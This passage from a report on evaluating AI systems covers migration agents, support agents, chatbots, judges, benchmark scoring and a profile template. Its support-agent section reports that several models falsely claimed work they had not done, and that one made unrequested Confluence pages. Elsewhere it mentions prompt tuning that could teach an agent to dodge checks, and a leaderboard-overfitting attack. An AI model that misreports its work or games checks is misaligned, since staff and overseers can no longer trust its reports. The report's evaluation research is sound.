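
| Level | Evidence | Main weakness |
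|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own report | Proves nothing independently |
| 1 | A check of the output's form | Misses errors of meaning |
| 2 | The output installs or runs | Misses wrong results that cause no error |
| 3 | Comparison with a reference answer | Can reject a valid answer that differs from the reference |
| 4 | Comparison with the real source system | Misses errors on inputs nobody tried |

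Progress at one level may not carry over to the next. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) gave language models a detailed specification for database migration, and the share of translated programs that loaded without errors rose from 72.0% to 97.3%. But in a comparison with a live Oracle database, 19 of 42 results were correct both with and without the specification.

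The levels can move in opposite directions. In *Token Optimization Strategies for LLM-Based Oracle-to-PostgreSQL Migration* (2026), adding information about the database to the prompt raised the share of valid SQL by 10 percentage points but lowered the measured match in meaning by about 9.

### Checking the test before blaming the model

When a result looks odd, the researchers work through a fixed list of questions. They first ask whether there was an outage, whether the test software or its inputs are faulty, whether an agent that does nothing would score well, and whether the difference is within the noise. They look for a fault in the application only after these checks, starting with whether it ran at all and ending with the quality of its answers.

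They adopted this order after several false alarms. A network outage once produced 109 "failed" migration units (a unit is one piece of database code, such as a table definition or a procedure). In another run, the researchers read all 61 failures by hand and ran the doubtful ones on a real Oracle database:

| What the failure was | Units |
|---|---|
| A real translation error | 27 |
| A correct translation that raised the same error as Oracle | 14 |
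| A test input that Oracle rejects too | 8 |
| A limitation of the test software | 8 |
| Nothing to translate | 4 |

Fewer than half of the failures were the model's mistakes.

A fault in the system can look like a fault in the test, although the researchers argue that only the reverse can happen. For example, if a model writes a query that exhausts the test database's memory, the crash may look like an outage, and the test would then count a bad translation as inconclusive.

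### An agent that does nothing

A metric $f$ may serve as a headline figure only if a real agent beats one that does nothing:

$$f(\text{do nothing}) + \varepsilon \le f(\text{real agent}), \qquad \varepsilon > 0$$

When the researchers applied this check to their migration agent, an empty migration outscored the agent on every headline metric they had published up to then. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports that the empty migration matched Oracle's behaviour exactly on 11 of 20 units, while the agent did so on one. The empty migration matched on those 11 because Oracle itself produces no output there.

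Another metric, whether PostgreSQL accepts the translated code, failed for a different reason. PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking whether the tables and procedures named inside it exist, so about 78% of the "accepted" verdicts gave no evidence that the code worked. Automatically tuning the prompts for acceptance could have taught the agent to put its code inside functions to avoid these checks.

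### When a difference counts

Repeated runs of the same test often give different scores. The test bed therefore reports a difference $\Delta$ between two average scores as an effect only if

$$|\Delta| > \text{range}_1 + \text{range}_2 + \tau,$$

where each range is the gap between the highest and lowest repeat, and $\tau$ is a tiny allowance for rounding.

The researchers applied this rule to a part of the support system that sorts messages by intent, meaning what the sender wants. They rewrote the descriptions of the intents and ran the old and new versions five times each on a set of 40 messages:

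| Model | Accuracy before | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 89.7% | +4.6 points | Effect |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.3% | −3.4 points | No result |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.1% | 0 | No change |

The 3.4-point drop could be noise by the paper's own rule, although the introduction presents it as a real loss. There is stronger evidence that the rewrite helped the weakest model and did not help the strongest. Switching from GPT-4.1 nano to Haiku raised the score by 7.4 points without any rewriting, and the researchers advise changing the model before trying a rewrite.

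All of these differences amount to very few messages. The percentages fit 35 scored messages better than 40, since 34 out of 35 is 97.1% and no whole number out of 40 gives that percentage. If 35 messages were scored, the 4.6-point gain is 1.6 messages per run and the 3.4-point loss is 1.2.

Haiku's accuracy was the same in all five repeats, but this doesn't show how well it would sort new messages. If the 35 messages are a random sample, its true accuracy could be from about 85% to over 99%. The noise rule doesn't account for this uncertainty because it measures only the variation between runs on the same messages.

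Grynets and colleagues also ran 40,000 simulated trials per setting to estimate how often the rule gives a wrong result. They compared it with Welch's test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. A false alarm means declaring an effect when there is none. The last two columns show, in standard deviations of a single run, how large a real difference must be for the method to detect it 80% of the time.

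| Repeats of each version | False alarms, noise rule | False alarms, Welch | Detectable difference, noise rule | Detectable difference, Welch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 4.65 | 3.51 |
| 5 | Below 0.01% | 4.4% | 5.78 | 2.09 |
| 10 | Below 0.01% | 4.7% | 7.17 | 1.32 |

The noise rule becomes less sensitive with more repeats, because extra runs make an unusually high or low score more likely and so widen the ranges. With five repeats and a real difference of two standard deviations, the rule detects it 2% of the time and Welch's test 77%.

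Under the test bed's rules, a difference that passes only Welch's test is "suggestive" and can't justify a change. That seems too cautious for a buyer with five or more repeats, who would miss many real improvements to avoid a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The simulation assumes that repeats are independent and follow a bell curve, which may not be true of real accuracy scores.

### What the migration agent reported and what Oracle showed

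The main migration test has 216 units from 34 Oracle files. The researchers count a unit as demonstrably correct if the agent accepted its own translation and Oracle's behaviour doesn't contradict it, or if the translation fails with exactly the error that Oracle raises. They ran the test before and after a round of fixes. The two middle rows follow from their other counts:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
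| Accepted by the agent | 93 | 114 |
| Accepted and not contradicted by Oracle | 84 | 89 |
| Failed exactly as Oracle does | 14 | 19 |
| Demonstrably correct | 98 | 108 |

After the fixes, the agent reported 114 successes and the researchers confirmed 108 correct units, or 50%. The totals are close, but they count different units. Of the 114 translations the agent accepted, 25 (22%) were wrong or unverifiable. The other 89, plus 19 correct units that had looked like failures, make up the 108.

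The agent's own count also overstated the progress, rising by 21 while the number of accepted units that passed the check rose by five.

Even the increase from 98 to 108 may be noise, because *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* reports that two runs with identical settings differed by about 10 units. The count later reached 167 of 224, but much of that rise came from repairs to the test software.

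The researchers found real translation errors in only 56 of the other 108 units. The agent never attempted nine others, the test software couldn't check 23, and the remaining 20 fell into other categories.

In a broader test, the success rate depends heavily on the level of evidence required. The agent accepted 1,330 of 1,448 short tasks (92%), but only 284 of them were installed or run in PostgreSQL. Most of the rest passed only a check of their form, because the code fragments refer to tables that the test data doesn't include.

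### Support agents that claim work they haven't done

The support test has 49 invented tasks, such as creating a ticket or passing on an urgent problem. The agent works on a frozen copy of the office systems, so no real customer gets an email. Six models ran each task once with LlamaIndex:

| Model | Tasks in which it changed something | False claims | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 0 | 9,465 |
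| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 0 | 2,516 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 11 | 5,384 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 14 | 2,055 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 | 9 | 3,147 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 2 | 1,953 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 completed about equally little of the work, but GPT-5.5's replies usually acknowledged this. For the manufacturer, this difference could matter more than a few points of task success. Staff can step in when a chatbot reports that it couldn't issue a refund, but if it falsely reports success, they won't know there is a problem until the customer complains.

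The researchers haven't yet scored whether the agents did the tasks correctly, and the number of changes an agent makes doesn't show this. That number would pass the do-nothing check, since an idle agent scores zero, but it also rewards unwanted work, such as the 13 Confluence pages Sonnet created that nobody had asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent no email in any of the tasks that asked for one. The dataset is also faulty, because 15 tasks need a contact address that none of the agent's tools can look up.

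In a separate comparison, GPT-4o ran the same tasks with four frameworks. All 49 runs with each framework finished normally, so all four would have a completion rate of 100%. However, the number of false claims ranged from 5 with CrewAI to 16 with AutoGen. CrewAI used about four times as many tokens as the others.

Depending on the model, the agent made between 0.5 and 1.8 changes per task on average. In the comparison of frameworks, the average varied only between 0.4 and 0.7. This suggests that the choice of model matters more than the choice of framework, but the researchers tested the frameworks only with GPT-4o and ran each task once. The framework might matter more with another model.

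### A chatbot that passed every test, then half of them

For the chatbot, the researchers screened nine models, then ran three finalists 15 times each, with three runs on each of five scenarios. Average correctness was 0.995 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.989 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.977 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three passed every run. Haiku was the fastest, at 9.8 seconds per answer compared with Terra's 11.6.

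After choosing Terra, the researchers tested it on all ten scenarios, and it passed five. In four of the failures, the chatbot never made the required document search. In the fifth failure, its answer cited only one of the two required groups of sources. The five scenarios in the final comparison were evidently too easy to reveal these problems.

The chatbot uses a separate model, the router, to decide when to call a tool. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the router improved tool use in all four search failures and turned two of them into passes. An overall pass rate would not have shown which part to replace.

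### Judges that change their minds

GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from the same family as Terra, graded Terra's answers for correctness. Earlier research has found that language models tend to favour their own answers, and Terra's lead over Haiku was only 0.006. The ranking could easily change if a model from another company did the grading.

Judges can also give different verdicts on the same input. In the migration work, one judge did so on 16.2% of repeated items, even with the temperature setting, which controls randomness, at zero. The paper doesn't report how many items this figure is based on.

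Changed verdicts partly cancel out in a total score. If 16 of 100 pass-or-fail verdicts change, and each is equally likely to change in either direction, the total typically moves by about $\sqrt{16} = 4$ points, which is still enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores. When only a single item matters, such as one customer's complaint, no other changes can offset an error.

A stable judge could still be wrong. In an earlier study by the group, three judges looked for defects in 247 database specifications. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good and on defective specifications, was between 0.81 and 0.89. A rule based only on specification length scored 0.88. But the judges named the right type of defect in 84–92% of the defective specifications, which is useful to someone who has to fix them.

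Careful instructions don't necessarily solve this. In *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026), a judge with a specially tuned prompt rejected one of 33 correct results but caught only 68 of 104 faulty ones.

EPAM's test bed lets judges explain and prioritise problems but not decide whether a system passes. This works for database code because a computer can run it. It is harder to do for free-form chatbot answers, and the choice of Terra was still based partly on a judge's scores.

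### What a profile costs

Running the tests is cheap. A full run of the 216 migration units costs $3–4, or about 3–4 cents per demonstrably correct unit. At $4 a run, testing ten models five times each would cost $200. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 nano converted 1,802 Oracle files for about $1.20, and the judge cost about $3.

Control runs and repeats raise the cost, and the researchers estimate that their rules make an evaluation two to three times as expensive as a simple one. Usage limits can matter more than price. A model that cost about a quarter as much per token couldn't finish one migration run because its daily limit was 2 million tokens instead of 20 million.

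Staff time is probably the largest cost, but the paper doesn't measure it. People had to write the expected results, read the failures and repair the test software. By October 2026, only the chatbot and the file-conversion test ran inside the shared test bed, while the migration agent and the support agent still had separate test systems.

The strict comparison rule also creates work. If the manufacturer added 20 recent complaints to its test set, it would have a new dataset version and would need to rerun every model it still wanted to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, can compare models evaluated on different tests.

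### How far to trust the results

The profiles are mostly empty. The file-conversion test covers one model, the support test six and the repeated chatbot test three. Many results come from single runs. In the text-to-SQL study, three attempts at the same task produced both right and wrong answers in 65 of 144 cases, so one attempt often doesn't show how reliably a model does a task. The six models in the support test are also older than the current leaders, so their rates of false claims may not apply to newer models.

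The researchers built the applications, wrote the method and evaluated both. The person who wrote the intent descriptions also labelled the test messages, which probably makes the accuracy figures too high. The researchers don't promise public access to the data and code in the paper. But the group has published results unfavourable to its own systems, such as the empty migration that beat its agent. It is therefore unlikely to have inflated its results deliberately, though it may have made mistakes that an outsider would notice.

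The paper also doesn't test whether profiles lead to better choices. A direct test would have some teams choose a model from a leaderboard and others from a profile, then compare how the chosen models perform on new work. Without such a test, the case for the test bed rests on the errors its checks have caught. Those errors justify using the checks, whether or not a company builds the whole system.

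### Adding captions or defect inspection

According to Grynets and colleagues, an application can be added to the test bed only if it has representative test material with a defensible correct result, can be reset between runs and has a record of all settings. Its evaluator must also give correct results when tested with agents that do nothing, with negative cases and over repeated runs.

For live captions, the manufacturer could record some meetings, have people transcribe them and play the recordings to each system at normal speed. The attributes could be word error rate (WER), the share of negations preserved and the 99th-percentile delay. The evaluation context would need to include the hardware and the rules for cleaning up transcripts. The existing applications reach all their models through one online gateway for language models, so a speech recogniser on a local computer would need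 another connection.

Delay, like ConsumerBench's SLO attainment, would fail the do-nothing check, because a system that outputs only blank captions would never be counted as late. Word error rate (WER) would pass the check, since a blank transcript misses every word and so has a WER of 100%.

If 2% of boards were defective, an inspection program that called every board good would be 98% accurate, but its share of defects found would be zero. The strongest evidence would come from boards that technicians had also examined under a microscope or tested electrically, because someone labeling from the photograph alone can miss the same faint crack as the detector.

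The noise rule would not work for most defect detectors. A detector normally gives the same result each time it processes the same photograph, so both ranges would be zero. The rule would then count a difference on even a single photograph as an effect. McNemar's test, which the researchers already use for one migration comparison, would work better. It considers only the cases that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If detector A alone were right on 12 photographs and detector B alone on 5, the manufacturer would need more photographs before choosing A, because two equally good detectors would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time.

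## Ways to compare systems that have separate profiles

EPAM's strict comparison rule prevents false comparisons, but it leaves few valid ones if every team designs its own profile. Suppose two vendors of captioning software test on different recordings, with different time limits and different rules for cleaning up transcripts. Both profiles may suit live captions well, but the circuit-board manufacturer can't use them to tell which product is better. A profile has to fit its application and have enough in common with other profiles for buyers to compare systems.

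### What to fix or record

Testers need to hold six things constant, or at least write them down:

- **System version:** the exact model, and the company or software that runs it.
- **Data:** the test items and their version.
- **Settings:** the prompt, the randomness, the amount of reasoning and the longest answer allowed.
- **Scoring rule:** how a program finds the answer in the output, what counts as correct and what happens to missing answers.
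- **Hardware:** the machine, the load and whatever else is running on it.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of items and repeats, with a margin of error.

The scoring rule alone can reverse a ranking. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models. They scored multiple-choice answers on one of the benchmarks, RedSage-Bench, in two ways. In the first, the model wrote a reply and a program searched it for the chosen option. In the second, the model wrote nothing, and the program picked the option the model gave the highest probability.

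| Model | Written reply | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Each model beats the other by at least 27 points under one of the two rules. A buyer who compared Gemma-4's result from probabilities with Qwen3.6's result from written replies would think the models were equally good. Berriche and colleagues don't consider either rule better in general. For the manufacturer's support chat, the written reply is closer to what a customer sees.

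Answers that the scoring program can't read can distort a score even more. On a task from another benchmark, only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable, and both were correct. The benchmark's scoring rule excludes unreadable answers, so the score was 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. With a standard procedure for prompting and reading answers, the model scored 70.9%.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a third benchmark because of a similar settings problem. The test limited answers to five tokens, but the service running the model required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. With a limit of 16, the model scored 81.4%.

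The auditors then standardised nine settings wherever the benchmarks allowed it. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The new rankings aren't definitive, because some of the standard settings are debatable too, but they are based on the same rules for every model.

Even the exact name of a model isn't enough to identify a system. Many companies host the same open-weight models, and each hosted version is called an endpoint. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 endpoints of six models with its own reference installations on three tests. An endpoint's score is the average of its three results, each expressed as a percentage of the reference result. Twenty-four endpoints scored below their reference by more than the margin of error. If all the endpoints had matched their references, only two or three would have done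 so by chance.

The size of the problem depends on the model. All 22 endpoints of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were in line with the reference, while 10 of the 26 GLM-5.3 endpoints fell below it. One GLM-5.3 endpoint cut answers off at 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 63.6% for the reference.

Two endpoints of Muse Spark Open lost accuracy only when using software tools, because they returned text such as booking numbers in the wrong format. On the other two tests, they were within two points of the reference. Such an endpoint would be a poor choice for a chatbot that issues refunds, but it might summarise documents well.

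(An endpoint that is "in line" may still be slightly worse. The margins of error averaged about four points, so the test could miss a small loss.)

A shared format for results makes gaps in the record easier to see. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a public database that records who produced each result, which model they tested, which settings they used and how to read the score. Contributors may leave fields blank, and the database keeps conflicting results for the same model visible. In the records collected so far, model providers named the platform that ran the model only 2% of the time and gave the temperature setting less than a quarter of the time. The database covers text models best and only partly supports tests that involve images or sound, so it would help the manufacturer more with its chatbot than with captions or inspection.

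Good records show whether two results are comparable, but they don't make them so. Evaluators have tried at least five ways of doing that.

### The same grid for every system

Researchers at Stanford University launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in 2022. Its core is a grid of 16 kinds of task and seven metrics, including accuracy, robustness and efficiency. Until then, the average language model had results for about 18% of those tasks. The researchers tested 30 models themselves and raised the figure to 96%. Missing results appear as empty cells in the grid, so a vendor can't leave out a weak result without readers being able to see the gap.

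HELM's results also seem to be reproducible. IBM Research reports that when the EveryEvalEver team reran models on HELM's tasks, most scores matched the official ones, and the team traced the exceptions to differences in procedure.

Later versions extend the idea to models that interpret images (VHELM, 2024) and models that process sound (AHELM, 2025). They share eight headings, such as knowledge, reasoning, fairness and robustness. VHELM adds visual perception, while AHELM adds audio perception and emotion detection. AHELM also includes three simple systems in which a speech recogniser passes its transcript to a text model. One of these finished in the top six of 17 systems, so a buyer who considered only models built for audio would have missed a strong candidate.

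The same heading can cover different measurements, though. Robustness can mean coping with a noisy recording in one grid and with an altered picture or a misspelled question in another. If a captioning system and an inspection system both scored 80% for robustness, they wouldn't necessarily be equally reliable. Neither extension has a heading for speed or cost, so the manufacturer couldn't use them to check whether captions arrive in time.

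HELM originally summarized a model's performance as the share of head-to-head comparisons it won, so the result depended on which other models were in the list. HELM Capabilities, a 2025 edition with five harder tasks, uses the model's average score instead.

### Ratings within each task

Systems can also be rated separately for each task using the same procedure. AI Energy Score does this for energy use across ten tasks, including speech recognition, text generation and object detection. For each task, testers run the model on 1,000 items using the same type of Nvidia GPU, measure the energy used and give the model one to five stars. The leaderboard had 166 models at launch, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*.

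The manufacturer could use the stars to compare one object detector with another, and the leaderboard also gives the energy in watt-hours. But each task has its own star scale, so a speech recogniser with five stars doesn't necessarily use less energy than an object detector with two. Text generation has separate scales for models of different sizes.

The project's documentation describes two different rules for the stars. One divides the range of energy use into five equal bands, and the other puts a fifth of the models in each band. The published ratings fit the equal bands. These are five text models from one class, with energy in watt-hours per 1,000 queries. The last column shows what would happen if someone added a model that used 30,000:

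| Model | Energy | Stars | Stars after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 547 | 5 | 5 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 1,479 | 5 | 5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 9,462 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11,811 | 1 | 4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 12,791 | 1 | 3 |

Gemma would gain three stars without using any less energy. A contract that required "at least four stars" would therefore be unwise, while a limit in watt-hours would still refer to the same amount of energy.

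The star ratings also don't measure output quality, so a tiny model that gives poor answers can earn all five stars. Energy use depends heavily on settings. Fortune (2025) reported that in the project's December 2025 study of 40 models, those that used step-by-step reasoning consumed 30 times more power on average than those that lacked it or had it switched off.

The AI Energy Score project plans to update its leaderboard about every six months, but the entries date from February and December 2025. A buyer in late 2026 may not find the newest models there.

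### A total with its layers published

Engineers who test mobile networks face much the same problem as buyers of AI, because phone calls, video and web browsing need different metrics. The European standards body ETSI publishes a guide to combining them, ETSI's *Best practices for robust network QoS benchmark testing and scoring* (2023). Each metric has a bad limit and a good limit, and a measured value $x$ scores

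$$100 \times \frac{x - \text{bad}}{\text{good} - \text{bad}},$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. In the guide's worked example, calls in a city take 4.2 seconds to connect. The bad limit is 10 seconds and the good limit is 3, so the score is $100 \times (-5.8)/(-7) \approx 83$. Connection time counts for 15% of telephony, and telephony for 40% of the city's total, so the metric contributes about 5 of a possible 6 points. The network scores 56.4 in the city and 42.8 in rural areas, and weights of 60% and 40% give an overall score of 51.

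The limits are fixed in advance, so, unlike with the energy stars, a new competitor can't change anyone's score. ETSI also asks testers to publish the weights and limits, the underlying measurements, the number of samples, the devices, the routes and the test method. To estimate uncertainty, it suggests randomly resampling the measurements, recalculating the score, and repeating this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the score might change in another test campaign.

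Publishing the layers lets readers remove what they don't need. The testing firm umlaut and the magazine connect rate British networks out of 1,000 points, from drive and walk tests of calls and data and from measurements on customers' phones. These are the results from umlaut and connect's *The 2026 Mobile Network Test in the United Kingdom* (2025):

| | EE | Vodafone | Three | VMO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
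| Voice (maximum 270) | 255 | 234 | 221 | 229 |
| Data (maximum 480) | 440 | 365 | 364 | 341 |
| Customers' phones (maximum 250) | 225 | 209 | 214 | 198 |
| Total | 920 | 808 | 799 | 768 |

EE leads in every layer, so it would come first whatever the weights. Second place depends on the weights. Without the voice tests, Three has 578 points and Vodafone 574, so someone who rarely makes phone calls might prefer Three. The report also gives results by city, and Vodafone comes fourth in both Birmingham and Liverpool.

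People still have to choose the limits and weights. ETSI's guide gives two example sets, and cities count for 50% of the total in one and 80% in the other. In the worked example, web pages take 3.6 seconds to load. Under the first set, where the bad limit is 3 seconds, that scores zero, the same as a 30-second load time would. Under the second set, with limits of 4 and 1.5 seconds, a load time of 3.6 seconds would score 16.

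Different test methods can also produce different winners. Ookla published two reports on U.S. mobile networks for the second half of 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *How Network Testing Methods Shape U.S. Mobile Rankings* (2026), T-Mobile led on most measures in the report based on customers' own speed tests, while Verizon won the overall award in the report based on professional testing with standard phones. The second report gives more weight to reliability and to a network's slowest connections. Published layers help readers understand such a disagreement but don't resolve it.

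The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) applies a similar method to individual phone apps. ITU's *Testbed framework for mobile application quality of service and quality of experience* (2024) covers eight uses, including video meetings and cloud gaming, and scores each session before aggregating the results. In a presentation of an earlier draft, ITU (2022) proposed taking the weights from a panel of people. The manufacturer could do this for live captions by asking employees to rate captions with different delays and error rates, then deriving the weights from their ratings.

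ETSI's 2023 guide is still the current edition, and ITU lists its framework as in force. Both cover networks, so their limits for web pages or video can't be applied directly to AI systems.

### Weights chosen by the user

If buyers disagree about weights, a website can let them choose their own. Researchers have already built such interfaces, including a prototype language-model leaderboard on which users reweight different kinds of prompt. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study what this does to the reliability of a benchmark. If model $f$ has an error of $r_j(f)$ on criterion $j$, its score under weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$ is

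$$\text{score}_w(f) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\, r_j(f), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j = 1,$$

and the lowest score wins. One of their examples has three models and two criteria:

| Model | Error on criterion 1 | Error on criterion 2 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first model is best if only criterion 1 counts, the third if only criterion 2 counts, and the second if both count equally. Users can therefore choose a model that suits their own priorities.

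The drawback comes from reusing the same test data. Developers see their results, adjust their models and resubmit them. Some changes happen to help only with the particular questions in the test, and a developer who keeps those changes gradually fits the model to the test. On a leaderboard with one ranking, a developer who reacts only to clear new records learns little from each submission. With many possible weightings, far more submissions can set a record under at least one of them, so developers can learn more about the hidden questions.

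Allouah and Duchi prove how much test data is needed in the worst case to keep the best scores accurate over $k$ submissions. For a fixed number of criteria, the required number of test items grows in proportion to $\log k$. It grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$ once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of $\log k$. When submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, $\log k$ doubles but $\sqrt{k}$ increases tenfold. The $\sqrt{k}$ growth remains even if the leaderboard shows only an approximate winner and no scores.

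They also attacked four real language-model benchmarks, including two editions of HELM. The attack creates thousands of random rules, each sending some questions to one model and the rest to another. It keeps the rules that score well on the leaderboard and combines them by majority vote. The combined system has learned nothing useful, but it can still come first on the reused questions.

A false winner ranks first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. The attack produced one in an average of 95% of trials when the leaderboard showed results by task for every system that no earlier system had beaten, and in an average of 49% when it showed only new records in a single overall score. On HELM Lite, the two rates were 99.2% and 0.8%.

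These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. The manufacturer can protect itself by keeping some recent complaints, recordings and photographs out of all trials before the final choice. A public leaderboard could limit the weightings it offers, which would require less data but leave some users without the comparison they need.

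### A common scale of task demands

Unlike the designs so far, which all compare scores, ADeLe compares what the questions demand. Researchers at Microsoft and several universities introduced it in 2025. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of a subject. The researchers used this method to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models on them. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

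Suppose a chatbot has an ability of 4 for reasoning and 2 for specialised knowledge. It would probably handle a billing complaint that takes several steps to resolve but struggle with a question about solder chemistry, even if nobody had tested it on either. Its average score on old benchmarks would not be enough to predict this.

A program used these ratings to predict whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would answer individual questions correctly, and it was right about 88% of the time. This accuracy should be compared with that of always predicting success, which would be right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. The predictions are most valuable when a model's results are mixed.

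ADeLe's scales describe text, so they don't cover overlapping voices, strong accents or faint scratches, and they can't predict delay or price. Developers could add scales, such as one for the size of a defect in a photograph, but they would have to show that these predict failures. Much stronger models have also replaced the 15 in the original study, so a buyer would need ability scores for the newer models.

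### Choosing between systems A, B and C

The manufacturer's earlier choice of a server shows how minimum requirements, the Pareto set and weights can be used together. Relative to the reference system, A scored 4.0 for speech and 1.0 for both chat and vision. B scored 3.0 for speech, 1.6 for chat and 1.2 for vision, and C scored 1.7 for all three.

A is the fastest for speech, and C is the fastest for chat and vision. B is faster than A for chat and vision, and faster than C for speech. All three are therefore in the Pareto set, and the manufacturer can't rule any of them out without stating what it needs.

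A minimum requirement narrows the choice. This table applies the same minimum to every class and then takes the arithmetic mean of the remaining systems' scores, with equal weights:

| Minimum in every class | Systems left | Choice with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.0 | A, B and C | A |
| Above 1.0, up to 1.2 | B and C | B |
| Above 1.2, up to 1.7 | C | C |
| Above 1.7 | None | None |

With a minimum of 1.5, only C qualifies, so the weights don't matter. With a minimum of 1.1, B and C both qualify, and B ranks first under equal weights, with a mean of 1.93 against C's 1.70.

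The manufacturer can check how much that last choice depends on the weights. If chat and vision have equal weights, B stays ahead of C as long as speech has more than about 19% of the total weight. A company that held few meetings might well give speech less than that, and would then choose C.

The choice of B also depends on the reference system, because equal weights favour C when A is the reference. A minimum in requests per second would give the same shortlist with either reference. It therefore makes sense to set minimums in real units first, then use weights only to compare the systems that remain.

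### A one-page profile template

The template below is a synthesis of the practices in these examples, not an existing standard. The page begins with the six items that testers should fix or record, together with the test date. Then comes a common core, which has the same six rows for every application class but suitable units in each:

| Common core | Live captions | Support chat | Defect inspection |
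|---|---|---|---|
| Quality relative to a stated target | WER | Share of requests resolved | Share of defects found |
| SLO attainment | Words shown within the limit | Answers within the TTFT and TPOT limits | Photographs processed before the next board |
| Tail latency (99th percentile) | Delay from spoken word to final caption | TTFT and TPOT | Time per photograph |
| Cost | Per hour of audio | Per resolved request | Per 1,000 boards |
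| Energy | Per hour of audio | Per resolved request | Per 1,000 boards |
| Failure rate | Speech with no caption | Conversations that crash or get no answer | Photographs with no result |

The rest of the page has fields for one class only:

| Class | Specific fields |
|---|---|
| Speech | Negations, quantities and part numbers preserved; WER by accent and noise level |
| Chat | False claims of completed work; breaches of company policy; correct use of tools |
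| Vision | False alarms per 1,000 good boards; defects found by type and size; mAP with its overlap threshold |

Each request counts in every row that applies to it. If the chatbot crashes, for example, that request counts as unresolved, late and failed. Otherwise a system could improve its delay figures by dropping its slowest requests. Gemma-4 similarly scored 100% when only two readable answers were counted.

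The quality row should give the result, the target and a verdict of "met", "missed" or "unclear". For example, if the target is to resolve 80% of requests and a chatbot resolves 84% of a sample of 200, the 95% margin of error is about five points. The chatbot's true rate could be below the target, so the verdict is "unclear". If it resolved 84% of 800 requests, the margin would be about 2.5 points and the verdict would be "met".

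The manufacturer would choose a captioning system by comparing the live-caption pages of several systems. When one server has to run all three applications, a reader can compare them across the SLO row of the common core to see which service suffers, as long as the tester measured all three while they were running together. The percentages in that row shouldn't be averaged, because a late caption and a late inspection have different consequences.

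A single value in the tail latency row can't describe a system at every level of load. Where load varies a lot, the page should link to a throughput curve like those in MLPerf Endpoints.

### Objections to profiles

A profile with many measures lets a vendor choose which results to advertise. If two systems are equally good and the profile has ten independent measures, each system has a 99.9% chance of leading on at least one. Its vendor can then present that lead as if it were typical.

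Profiles make this easier, but totals don't prevent it, since T-Mobile and Verizon could each advertise a first place from the same company's reports. A publisher can require anyone who quotes one figure to include the core rows and a link to the full page. It can also mark empty fields "not measured", as EPAM does. These rules bind only those who agree to them, and a journalist may still quote just the most flattering figure.

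Profiles also cost more than a single test, as EPAM's researchers acknowledge. Shared records can reduce this cost. IBM Research reports that reproducing the results collected in EveryEvalEver would cost an estimated $370,000 at the upper end, even without tests of agents or reasoning models. A buyer can save more by testing in stages. The manufacturer could use published results to cut a list of 50 chatbots to five, check quality and delay on its own requests, and measure energy only for the last two. A small company that spends $100 a month on transcription probably shouldn't commission a full profile.

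The most serious objection is that minimum requirements look like technical facts but can contain value judgements. In the server example, raising the minimum from 1.2 to 1.25 removes B, although nothing about B has changed. For live captions, a limit of 8% on the average WER could admit a system that gets 5% of words wrong for most employees and 25% for those with a strong accent. If the second group makes up a tenth of the speech, the average is 7%, so whoever set the limit has accepted this outcome, perhaps without noticing.

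Choosing weights takes the same kind of judgement as setting minimums, so returning to an average wouldn't avoid the problem. A minimum is at least expressed in units that the people affected can understand and dispute. The profile should record who set each minimum and why, and show which systems would pass if it were slightly higher or lower. If a small change would alter the choice, as it would for B, the manufacturer should ask the people who will use the captions, the chatbot or the inspection results before it rejects a system.
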